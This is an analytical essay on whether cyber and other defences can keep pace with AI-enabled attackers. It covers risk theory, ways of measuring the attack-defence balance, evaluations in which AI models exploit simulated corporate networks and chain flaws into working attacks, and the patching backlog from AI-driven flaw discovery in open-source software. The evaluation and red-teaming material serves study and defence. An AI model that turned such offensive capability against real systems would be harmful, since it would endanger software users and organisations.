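An insurer with records of a hundred incidents has a 95% chance of having seen none above $1 billion. If it has seen none, the expected average of its recorded losses is about $5.5 million, half the true average. If the next incident costs $10 billion, the recorded average jumps to about $104 million. The insurer charged too little before the disaster and may charge far too much afterwards. With an exponent of 1 or less, the theoretical average would be infinite, and the average of past losses would never stabilise.

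Losses are more likely to have a heavy tail when something connects the victims. A criminal who has to deceive people one at a time needs many successes to cause a large loss. But a flaw in widely used software can expose all its users at once, as happened when worms spread among Windows computers in the 2000s. A contagious disease can also reach people the attacker never encountered.

### The case for learning as you go

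The political scientist Wildavsky thought societies spent too much effort trying to prevent harm. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he distinguished anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and tries to stop them, from resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear. The essay *Carrying the Fire* gives two of his examples. Forbidding a drug until its maker proves it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

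Wildavsky argued that most of the dangers people can imagine will never happen, and that nobody can reliably pick out the real ones beforehand. Precautions against the wrong dangers use up money and prevent experiments that people would have learned from, while wealth and adaptable organisations help with almost any danger. He compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 with one in Managua the following year, which was slightly weaker but killed far more people in a much poorer city. He also cited the ecologist Holling, who found that populations in stable climates were less able to withstand an occasional extreme than populations used to constant disturbance.

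Suppose officials list a hundred possible disasters, equally likely and equally damaging, of which only one will occur. They can either prevent ten of them or strengthen emergency services enough to halve the damage from any of them. If they cannot tell which disaster is coming, the first policy reduces expected damage by 10% and the second by 50%. Wildavsky's case is very strong under these assumptions. It weakens if the officials have good reason to single out one disaster, or if half of the damage would still be more than society could bear.

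Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore want governments to favour measures that would help in many futures, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders adopting AI. They also oppose most attempts to restrict who can obtain powerful AI.

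One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply. But prices had largely recovered the same day, so regulators were learning from a failure that did unusually little harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect society to have time to adapt, because AI spreads slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious about adopting AI, but attackers don't have the same reason to delay using it.

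### Dangers that allow no second attempt

Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years before his book, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) described a situation in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. A society in that position would have to anticipate any difficulty it could not recover from.

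In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some modern technologies create existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Nobody could learn from such a disaster afterwards, so he called the reactive approach "unworkable". He also doubted that people would fear these risks as much as they should, because their attitudes to risk come from wars, epidemics and accidents that humanity has survived many times.

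This argument is decisive in the case of human extinction. Most disasters that people could cause with AI would leave survivors who could learn from them, so the question in those cases is how much harm the first disaster would do.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), addressed disasters of this kind too. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

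- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law;
- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together;
- people have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

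Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists who discovered this could not have persuaded their colleagues to keep quiet without revealing why. Governments could have tried to confiscate all the glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. Hundreds of cities might have been destroyed, each by a different person.

A weapon that is harder to make can still be a black ball if a single use does enough damage. If five moderately skilled people could build a small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a sufficiently deadly biological agent, one successful group could kill billions with a single release.

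The more people have a devastating capability, the more likely it is that someone will use it. Suppose one person in a million would use a devastating weapon if they could, and each person decides independently. If 100,000 people have the capability, the chance that at least one would use it is about 10%. The chance rises to 63% with a million people and nearly 100% with ten million.

Critics can reasonably question each of these inputs. People who want to kill indiscriminately may lack the patience, skill or colleagues to succeed, so the proportion who are both willing and able could be far below one in a million. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability ends once protective technology can keep the damage acceptable at a reasonable cost. His general remedy is also alarming, since it involves much stronger preventive policing and global governance, including constant worldwide surveillance for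 some threats. A government with such powers could become oppressive and very hard to remove, so the remedy could itself be a mistake that society gets no chance to correct.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He attributes humanity's survival so far to luck. Morone and Woodhouse studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and concluded that luck was only part of the explanation. Regulators had also used sensible strategies, including large safety margins and advance testing. But their study covers only unintentional harm from civilian technology in the United States, whereas an attacker would search for the weakest point in a safety system.

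Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore agree that some dangers require prevention, but they disagree about how common those dangers are and whether anyone can recognise them in time. A long period without a catastrophe cannot resolve this disagreement, for the same reason that ten years without one barely help to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

### What can stand in for experience?

Defenders who cannot wait for a disaster can try to learn from near misses. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station exposed poor management and errors in design, maintenance and operation. On average, it gave people living within fifty miles less than 1% of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year. Regulators responded by changing operator training, control panels, maintenance and emergency procedures.

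People can draw different lessons from the same near miss, however. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that it refuted his view that avoiding all risk is the greatest risk. He took it as evidence that accidents are a normal part of life. Morone and Woodhouse criticise nuclear regulators for moving from issue to issue in response to events, which can draw their attention to less important problems. Secrecy can also delay learning. Scholars learned of many dangerous Cold War incidents only after governments opened their archives and retired officials spoke, and they still disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war.

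Exercises let people make mistakes without hurting anyone. Pilots and air traffic controllers practise emergencies in simulators, and the nuclear industry adopted the same method for its operators. Exercises work best when the instructors know what an emergency will look like. Morone and Woodhouse regard air traffic control as unusual because controllers have nearly complete information and a limited number of things can go wrong. A hospital can rehearse a cyberattack to find out whether its staff can work without computers, but it has to guess what the attacker will do.

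Experts can also deliberately try to make a system fail. In computer security and AI this is called red-teaming, and AISI's simulated network attacks are one example. Such tests reveal weaknesses before criminals use them, but they cannot show that none remain. Reactor tests have a similar limit. In 1985 engineers cut off the coolant to a small reactor in Idaho to study the radioactive material that a serious accident would release. Melting down a full-sized reactor would be dangerous and would still show only one of the many ways a meltdown could happen.

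Where even a small test is impossible, people may have only calculation to rely on. Before the first nuclear explosion, in 1945, physicists calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Nine years later, American scientists predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because the scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom observes that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not the earlier one.

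Natural outbreaks and industrial accidents provide more realistic experience, but they can kill many people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists developed vaccines within a year of identifying the virus, but well over a million people had died by then. A 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people and injured nearly 200,000. Such events show how quickly hospitals and governments can respond. They are less informative about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the time and place and may prepare for the expected response.

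The most successful combination of these methods in Morone and Woodhouse's study concerned recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the 1970s many people feared that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. The National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, at first prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Researchers then tested worst cases, concentrating on the strain of bacteria that laboratories used most. As results and experience accumulated, the agency gradually lifted all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. By 1988 scientists had carried out thousands of experiments without any known harm to health.

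This approach made it safe to learn by trial and error, because containment would probably have kept a mistake small and the agency could have tightened its rules again. A company can release a closed AI model in a similar way, starting with a few users, but it has to discover any one-shot harm before publishing a model's weights.

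## How can anyone tell whether defences are keeping pace?

Nobody can observe expected harm directly, so people have to judge defences by other measures, such as the money each side spends, the days a company takes to repair a flaw, or the losses victims report. Each of these figures can improve while defenders fall behind.

### What an attack costs and what it is worth

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio divides what an attacker must spend to succeed by what the defender spends, so it captures the most obvious effect of AI, which is to make attacks less expensive. If AI cuts the cost of a successful break-in from $1 million to $100,000 and the victim still spends $1 million on security, the ratio falls from 1:1 to 1:10. But calculating the ratio requires knowing the least the attacker could have spent and still succeeded, and even the attacker's own accounts would show only what the attacker did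 spend. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million.

The ratio also leaves out what each side stands to gain. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) examines Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that the United States and Israel used against Iranian uranium enrichment facilities in 2010. Slayton estimated that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran spent tens of millions on defence. The defender seems to have had the advantage on cost alone, but both sides appeared to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, a $300 million attack would pay for itself by delaying the programme for eleven days, so neither side had much reason to worry about the cost.

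In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Slayton proposed counting benefits as well as costs. If B stands for the benefit of an operation and C for its cost, the comparison is between

B(attack) − C(attack) and B(defence) − C(defence).

This helps to show whose behaviour cheap AI will change. Saving $1 million will hardly matter to a government that expects to gain billions from an attack, but lower costs may make a whole class of crimes profitable for a thief who hopes to steal $5,000 from each victim.

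Both benefits and costs are hard to establish, however. The political scientist Valeriano objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier, and suggested estimating an attack's chance of success from public breaches and wargames. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton replied that many victims keep breaches secret and that intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. She had asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's annual cyber exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. The organisers did not count, because recording attempts would have distracted the participants, and they considered the exercise too artificial to give good data. Slayton described her own Stuxnet figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, made with hindsight about an unusually well-documented case.

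### Speed, losses and checkpoints

Time is easier to measure than cost. Defenders can compare how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its disclosure with how long users of the affected software take to fix it. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, cite figures for both. According to Google, the time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2023. Cobalt, a company that tests its clients' security by trying to break in, found that the median time to fix a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in about 2024.

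If the two sets of figures were comparable, the period of exposure would have shrunk from 49 days to 32, even though defenders would have gone from taking less than twice as long as attackers to taking more than seven times as long. The number of days matters more to a victim than the ratio, unless attackers can also do more damage each day. Google and Cobalt count different flaws, so the difference in days is only a rough guide. The comparison also leaves out zero-days, which attackers exploit before they are disclosed. By Google's count, zero-days made up about 70% of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2023.

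Losses per unit of activity, such as the money stolen for every $1,000 of payments, measure harm more directly and allow for growth. If fraud losses rise from $100 million to $150 million while payments double, the rate of loss falls by a quarter. But the measured rate misses losses that victims don't notice or report, and a few years of low losses are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The rate also omits the burden of the defences. A bank could eliminate payment fraud by blocking every payment, and Lohn counts the frustration of remembering thirty passwords as part of the burden of living with attackers.

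Defenders can measure the share of attacks they stop at a checkpoint. This shows whether a particular defence works, but harm can grow even if the share stays constant. Suppose a bank stops 95% of 1,000 fraudulent payments, so 50 get through. If AI helps criminals make 20,000 attempts, the same rate lets 1,000 through, and the bank would have to stop 99.75% to get back to 50. To calculate the rate, the bank also has to know about the fraudulent payments it missed. Malicious orders for synthetic DNA may be so rare that real cases can never establish a reliable rate, and defenders would have to test the screening with decoy orders.

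### Healey and Jain's indicators

The most sustained attempt to combine such figures is a Columbia University project led by Healey, a former White House cyber official. In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, Healey (2024) argued that nobody had measured cybersecurity as a whole partly because policymakers had never defined success. He and Jain define winning as a lasting shift in advantage away from attackers across all of cyberspace.

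One way to tell is to work out what we would expect to see if defenders were gaining, then look for it in figures that companies already publish. The order matters because a number on its own can be ambiguous. Google observed 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than the year before. Attackers may have found more flaws, or faster patching may have forced them to replace old ones.

Healey and Jain sort their indicators into threat (what attackers have to do), vulnerability (how weak the software is) and consequence (how much harm results). Some of the main findings are:

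| Group | Expected if defenders are gaining | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers need harder techniques | A shift towards harder techniques since 2021, and about 25% fewer breaches that depend on tricking a person |
| Threat | Companies find intruders sooner | A fall from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen |
| Vulnerability | Software has fewer serious flaws | 52% of scanned applications had none of the most critical types of web flaw in 2025, up from 32% in 2020 |
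| Consequence | Incidents become rarer | A typical firm is 3.7 times more likely to have one than in 2008 |
| Consequence | Losses shrink | The median loss relative to a firm's revenue is nearly eight times higher than in 2008 |
| Consequence | Ransoms fall | Criminals who lock up victims' files for ransom took 35% less in 2024, though the number of victims was at or near a record |

Measures of threat and vulnerability have mostly improved, while measures of consequences have mostly got worse. Healey and Jain suggest that better defences may drive out the weakest attackers and leave fewer but more dangerous ones. The sources of the data may also explain some of the contrast, because a company that pays for security tests is probably better defended than one that does not. Since 2008 the largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses have become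 twice as likely to suffer one.

In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, the security specialist Schneier called Healey and Jain's framework the first for measuring how everyone is doing collectively. Healey and Jain accept that much of the data is flawed and look for trends that several independent sources confirm. They found no solid count of deaths from cyber incidents.

A fall in the time to exploitation could mean that faster patching is forcing attackers to hurry, which is why the article's framework treats it as a good sign, but it could also mean that AI is helping attackers write exploits faster. Indicators of consequences are a better guide to whether society could manage without limits on AI models, and most of them were already getting worse when the article appeared in July 2025.

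No one seems to have tried to put cyber intrusion, fraud, disinformation, chemical weapons and biological weapons on one scale. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, a 2025 proposal for measuring resilience to advanced AI, but resilience is only part of the balance between attack and defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses steering that balance in each field separately. A common scale would have to weigh stolen money against deaths and damaged elections, and people would reasonably disagree about the weights.

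### Why tests of AI models can mislead

Developers and governments test AI models much more often than anyone measures the balance between attack and defence. Many of these tests measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Others measure what the system can do alone. Testers have mostly studied the attacker's side in both cases, so the results are an incomplete substitute for measuring the balance. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that cyber evaluations focus primarily on offensive capabilities and calls for similar tests of defensive ones.

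A simple calculation shows why the attacker's uplift is not enough. Suppose that attackers make N attempts, a fraction p of them would succeed against an undefended target, and defenders stop a fraction s of those. The number of successful attacks is

N × p × (1 − s).

With 1,000 attempts, p = 10% and s = 50%, there are 50 successful attacks. If AI doubles p to 20% but also helps defenders raise s to 80%, the number falls to 40. If cheap AI also triples the number of attempts, it rises to 120. A laboratory study of uplift measures only p, so in both cases it would correctly show that attackers had become twice as effective, although harm fell by a fifth in the first case and more than doubled in the second.

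Even p is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a cyber test can overstate the danger if the model saw the answers in training. It can understate the danger if testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, or if the model gets stuck on something a human partner could easily handle. In biology and chemistry, laws and treaties restrict realistic experiments, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Many early uplift studies were small and soon out of date. Developers also withhold some results because publishing them might help attackers. Chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones.

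A few researchers have tested AI attack and defence together. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests between two teams of AI agents. Each team had 15 minutes to protect its own computer and break into its opponent's identical one. The defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents gained access in 28.3%. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the computer's services running, and to 15.2% when they had to keep every intruder out as well. Neither stricter rate differed significantly from the attackers' rate, but with only 46 results for each side, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The defenders also started with full access to their own computers, while the attackers had only their target's address.

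The choice of standard can also bias results against defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), which concerns attacks on AI models themselves, observes that researchers count an attack as successful if it breaks one model under favourable conditions, but expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt.

For *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues had AI systems attack and repair the same software. On 209 publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs. The older model had more successful repairs than attacks only because it was worse at attacking. On software with flaws whose details were not public, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two settings and lower in three. In 92 of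 524 checks on repairs, some of which were unfinished, the original attack failed but another succeeded.

These experiments measure what AI agents do on their own, not how many organisations would use them. If a tool repairs 85% of flaws but only 40% of organisations adopt it, it repairs 34% of flaws overall. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly argues that theories of the balance between attack and defence matter in practice only if companies invest in defence. The main evidence about attackers' adoption of AI comes from incident reports, which rarely show whether an attack would have succeeded without it.

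### Is there a single balance to measure?

Some researchers doubt that better data would solve the problem. Lohn observes that people use "balance" to mean the likelihood of attack, the expense, the damage, or the power to coerce, and that these can move in different directions. For example, a small country might gain influence from being able to threaten a large country's computers, even if attacks became rarer. He concludes that defining a single balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable", and that it is more useful to ask how AI changes the existing situation.

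Slayton argues that an offence-defence balance exists only between particular adversaries with particular goals. The balance depends on how skilfully each side manages complex technology, and breaking into an information system is much cheaper than causing physical damage through one. An average for all of cyberspace would therefore not describe a large bank facing a thief or a small water company facing a foreign government.

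These objections are persuasive against any single score. But a limit on an AI model affects all of its potential users at once, so a government cannot decide on it by studying every pair of attacker and defender. It can instead ask the same five questions about each domain:

- Is there a checkpoint? It is useful only if attackers cannot go around it, for example by using a careless supplier, and if defenders can still inspect everything when the number of attempts grows.
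- How fast can defenders make a fix and install it? The time to compare this with is the adaptation buffer, and the slowest users matter as well as the average.
- Do failures show quickly, and can people trace their cause?
- Is the worst loss bounded? Harm is bounded if its size depends on what the attacker releases, because it does not spread by itself. A bounded harm can still be very large.
- Can victims recover? A bank can refund stolen money and a company can restore files from copies, but nobody can reverse a death.

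The answers should not simply be added up. Fast repairs can make up for a weak checkpoint if losses are limited and victims can recover, but not if the first serious attack could cause unlimited and irreversible harm.

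## Can software makers fix flaws faster than AI finds them?

Before a company can fix a flaw in its software, someone has to find and report it. The company then triages the report by checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. A programmer writes a patch, and the company tests that it works without breaking anything else before releasing it to users, who still have to install it. An attacker who finds the same flaw only needs an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the software's designers did not intend.

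People who find a flaw usually give the maker 90 days before they publish it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that finding flaws used to be the slowest step, but that AI has made checking, reporting and patching them the slowest part.

### What AI has sped up for attackers

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, where length means the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then beat even the faster trend. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking.

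These estimates are uncertain, partly because the test has become too easy for the models. AISI timed human experts on only slightly more than a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI cannot tell how long a task the model could complete.

AISI's simulated networks require a longer series of actions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it completed an attack on a second network, which no earlier model had managed.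 GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in three of ten attempts. In these tests the model faces no active defenders, starts inside the network, and is not penalised for setting off alarms.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and the evidence of a leap in AI's abilities is much clearer for exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 major organisations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many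 of the same flaws if people had spent as much on searching.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, noticed a similar difference when it ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other models found a fair number of the same flaws but stopped before working out whether an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview combined several minor flaws into one serious attack, wrote code to carry it out, ran the code and revised it when it failed.

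Defenders benefit from this too, because a programmer who receives a working exploit knows the flaw is real. But Cloudflare needed a lot of engineering to get good results. It estimates that one AI agent working alone usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line program, so it ran about fifty agents at once, each looking for one type of flaw in one place. A separate agent tried to disprove every finding, and another checked whether an outsider could reach the flaw. Attackers could build a similar system for open-source software, since anyone can read its code.

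### Can AI write the repairs as well?

The best-known early test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted the flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. According to DARPA, the finalists together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

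This was a strong result for defenders, but the 43 repairs are the combined total from seven systems, and each system alone probably made fewer. The organisers also knew where they had put the flaws and could prepare tests for the repairs. A programmer who maintains a real project has to decide whether an unexpected patch is correct, and may have to support it for years.

Newer models repaired most of the known flaws in Heldt and colleagues' experiment, but testing remains a bottleneck. When Cloudflare let Mythos Preview write its own patches, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare also says some security teams now aim to have a patch running within two hours of a flaw's publication. If the tests for unwanted side effects take a day, such a team can meet its target only by skipping them, and the bugs they would have caught may be worse than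 the flaw.

### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early access to models that the companies considered too dangerous to release freely. This created a natural experiment on whether a head start is enough to protect software. If it is, software makers should have fixed most of the flaws they found before attackers gained comparable models.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, announced access for about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to R&D World, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offers the model GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, with closer monitoring than usual. Both companies also have lower tiers, whose members get models that refuse fewer security tasks than the public versions.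 The detailed counts of repairs come from Anthropic's programme.

After a month, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. All of these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, and only Mozilla's 271 counts flaws that were fixed.

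Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, and so impersonate a bank. The maintainers have since patched it. For most of the other flaws, Anthropic does not know of a patch. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the company's totals to a security mailing list in May, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones in November:

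| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while the number of known patches grew by about three a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

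In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day periods had only just begun, it was probably missing some patches released without an announcement, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November, the 90-day periods for the flaws from May had ended. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about three-fifths of the flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. But some of the reports were duplicates or mistakes, so the true proportion could be lower.

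Anthropic also has a backlog. By November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the security firms it pays to check them had reviewed 6,376. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, sometimes at their request, so the maintainers had to do the triage.

Outsiders have had trouble verifying these numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the company's dashboard listed 421 patches, but its public ledger of individual flaws listed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

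He also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings its security firms had reviewed were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. That is weak evidence of error, because *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one. Garrity's finding about severity is more telling. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The backlog may therefore be less dangerous than Claude's ratings imply.

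Companies that own their code seem to have done much better at fixing flaws than volunteers. Anthropic says customers of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and suggests patches, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking. Anthropic attributes the difference to customers repairing their own software, without reporting flaws to an outside volunteer and waiting. It does not say how many flaws the customers left unfixed, so their repair rate is unknown. Still, the comparison suggests that staff and authority over the code now matter more than access to the best model.

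The head start was probably too short for the volunteers. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, an open-weight equivalent of April's Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. AISI cautioned that its estimate of the lag might not hold for such a large jump. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. In May, the technology chief of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that profits from such warnings, said defenders had three to five months before AI-driven exploits became normal, R&D World reported. By most of these estimates, the head start was over or nearly over by November. At that point, seven-eighths of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch.

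The experiment cannot show how many attacks early access prevented. Anthropic chose organisations with important software and, in many cases, large security teams, and there was no similar group without AI tools to compare them with. It is also unknown how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used.

### The view from curl

Most open-source projects are much smaller than Mozilla. One of the most important is curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations, on devices from phones to medical equipment. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented what it is like to receive the flood of AI reports.

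Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Garrity counts the other four as three false alarms and one ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026) stressed in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that there was only one vulnerability, and R&D World quotes him calling the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more or subtler problems than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI inferred that earlier tools had already found the flaws that Mythos Preview would otherwise have caught.

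Later discoveries suggest that more than a few flaws remained in curl. After Mythos Preview found one, a community effort found more, and according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, the maintainers fixed a record 18 in one release, including one that had been there for 25 years. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 flaws that year. A nearly clean result from one very capable model is therefore weak evidence of what other people will find with different tools. An attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed, as the example with ten hidden flaws showed.

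Curl used to receive many AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist, but these had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a harder problem, a very large number of mostly accurate reports. In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had volunteered to join sent 45 supposed security flaws in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

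These results conflict less with Anthropic's figures than they seem to. The firms that check findings for Anthropic judged 94% of them real, but that count includes problems that a maintainer would decline to treat as security flaws. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a security flaw by the maintainers' recently tightened standards. The models are good at noticing problems but much worse at judging whether they matter, so people still have to do that part of triage. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a maintainer had to write the fix.

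The maintainers were already overloaded. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before the fix is released. He considers the risk tolerable because the most serious flaws stay private, and says that researchers almost never underestimate how serious a flaw is when they report it. Dismissing minor flaws altogether would not work, because another organisation could still enter them in CVE, the international catalogue of known software flaws.

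Patches can also help attackers. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong, then attack users who have not updated or look for the same mistake elsewhere. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, many researchers immediately use AI models to look for similar errors or gaps in the repair. Those researchers report what they find, but a criminal could use the same method.

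### Could software start with fewer flaws?

If makers cannot repair flaws as fast as AI finds them, they could try to release software with fewer flaws. A company that searches its code before release can fix the flaws it finds before attackers can exploit them, and users have nothing to update. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview for such checks, but does not say how many flaws this prevents.

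The maker's advantage may not last, because an attacker can search the released code later with a better model. The maker therefore has to keep searching too. AI-written software also adds new flaws. In The Straits Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new era*, an executive at the security company CrowdStrike mentions speculation that the number of flaws catalogued each year could rise tenfold to 480,000. If so, even automatic triage would have to improve greatly to keep the backlog from growing.

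Memory-safe programming languages rule out a class of mistakes. In the older languages C and C++, a program can write past the end of the space set aside for its data, and an attacker may be able to use this to run their own code. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such errors before the program runs. Roughly two-thirds of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard in November involved a program reading or writing memory it should not have. That may exaggerate these errors' share of all flaws, since they often make a program crash, which makes them easier for an automated search to confirm.

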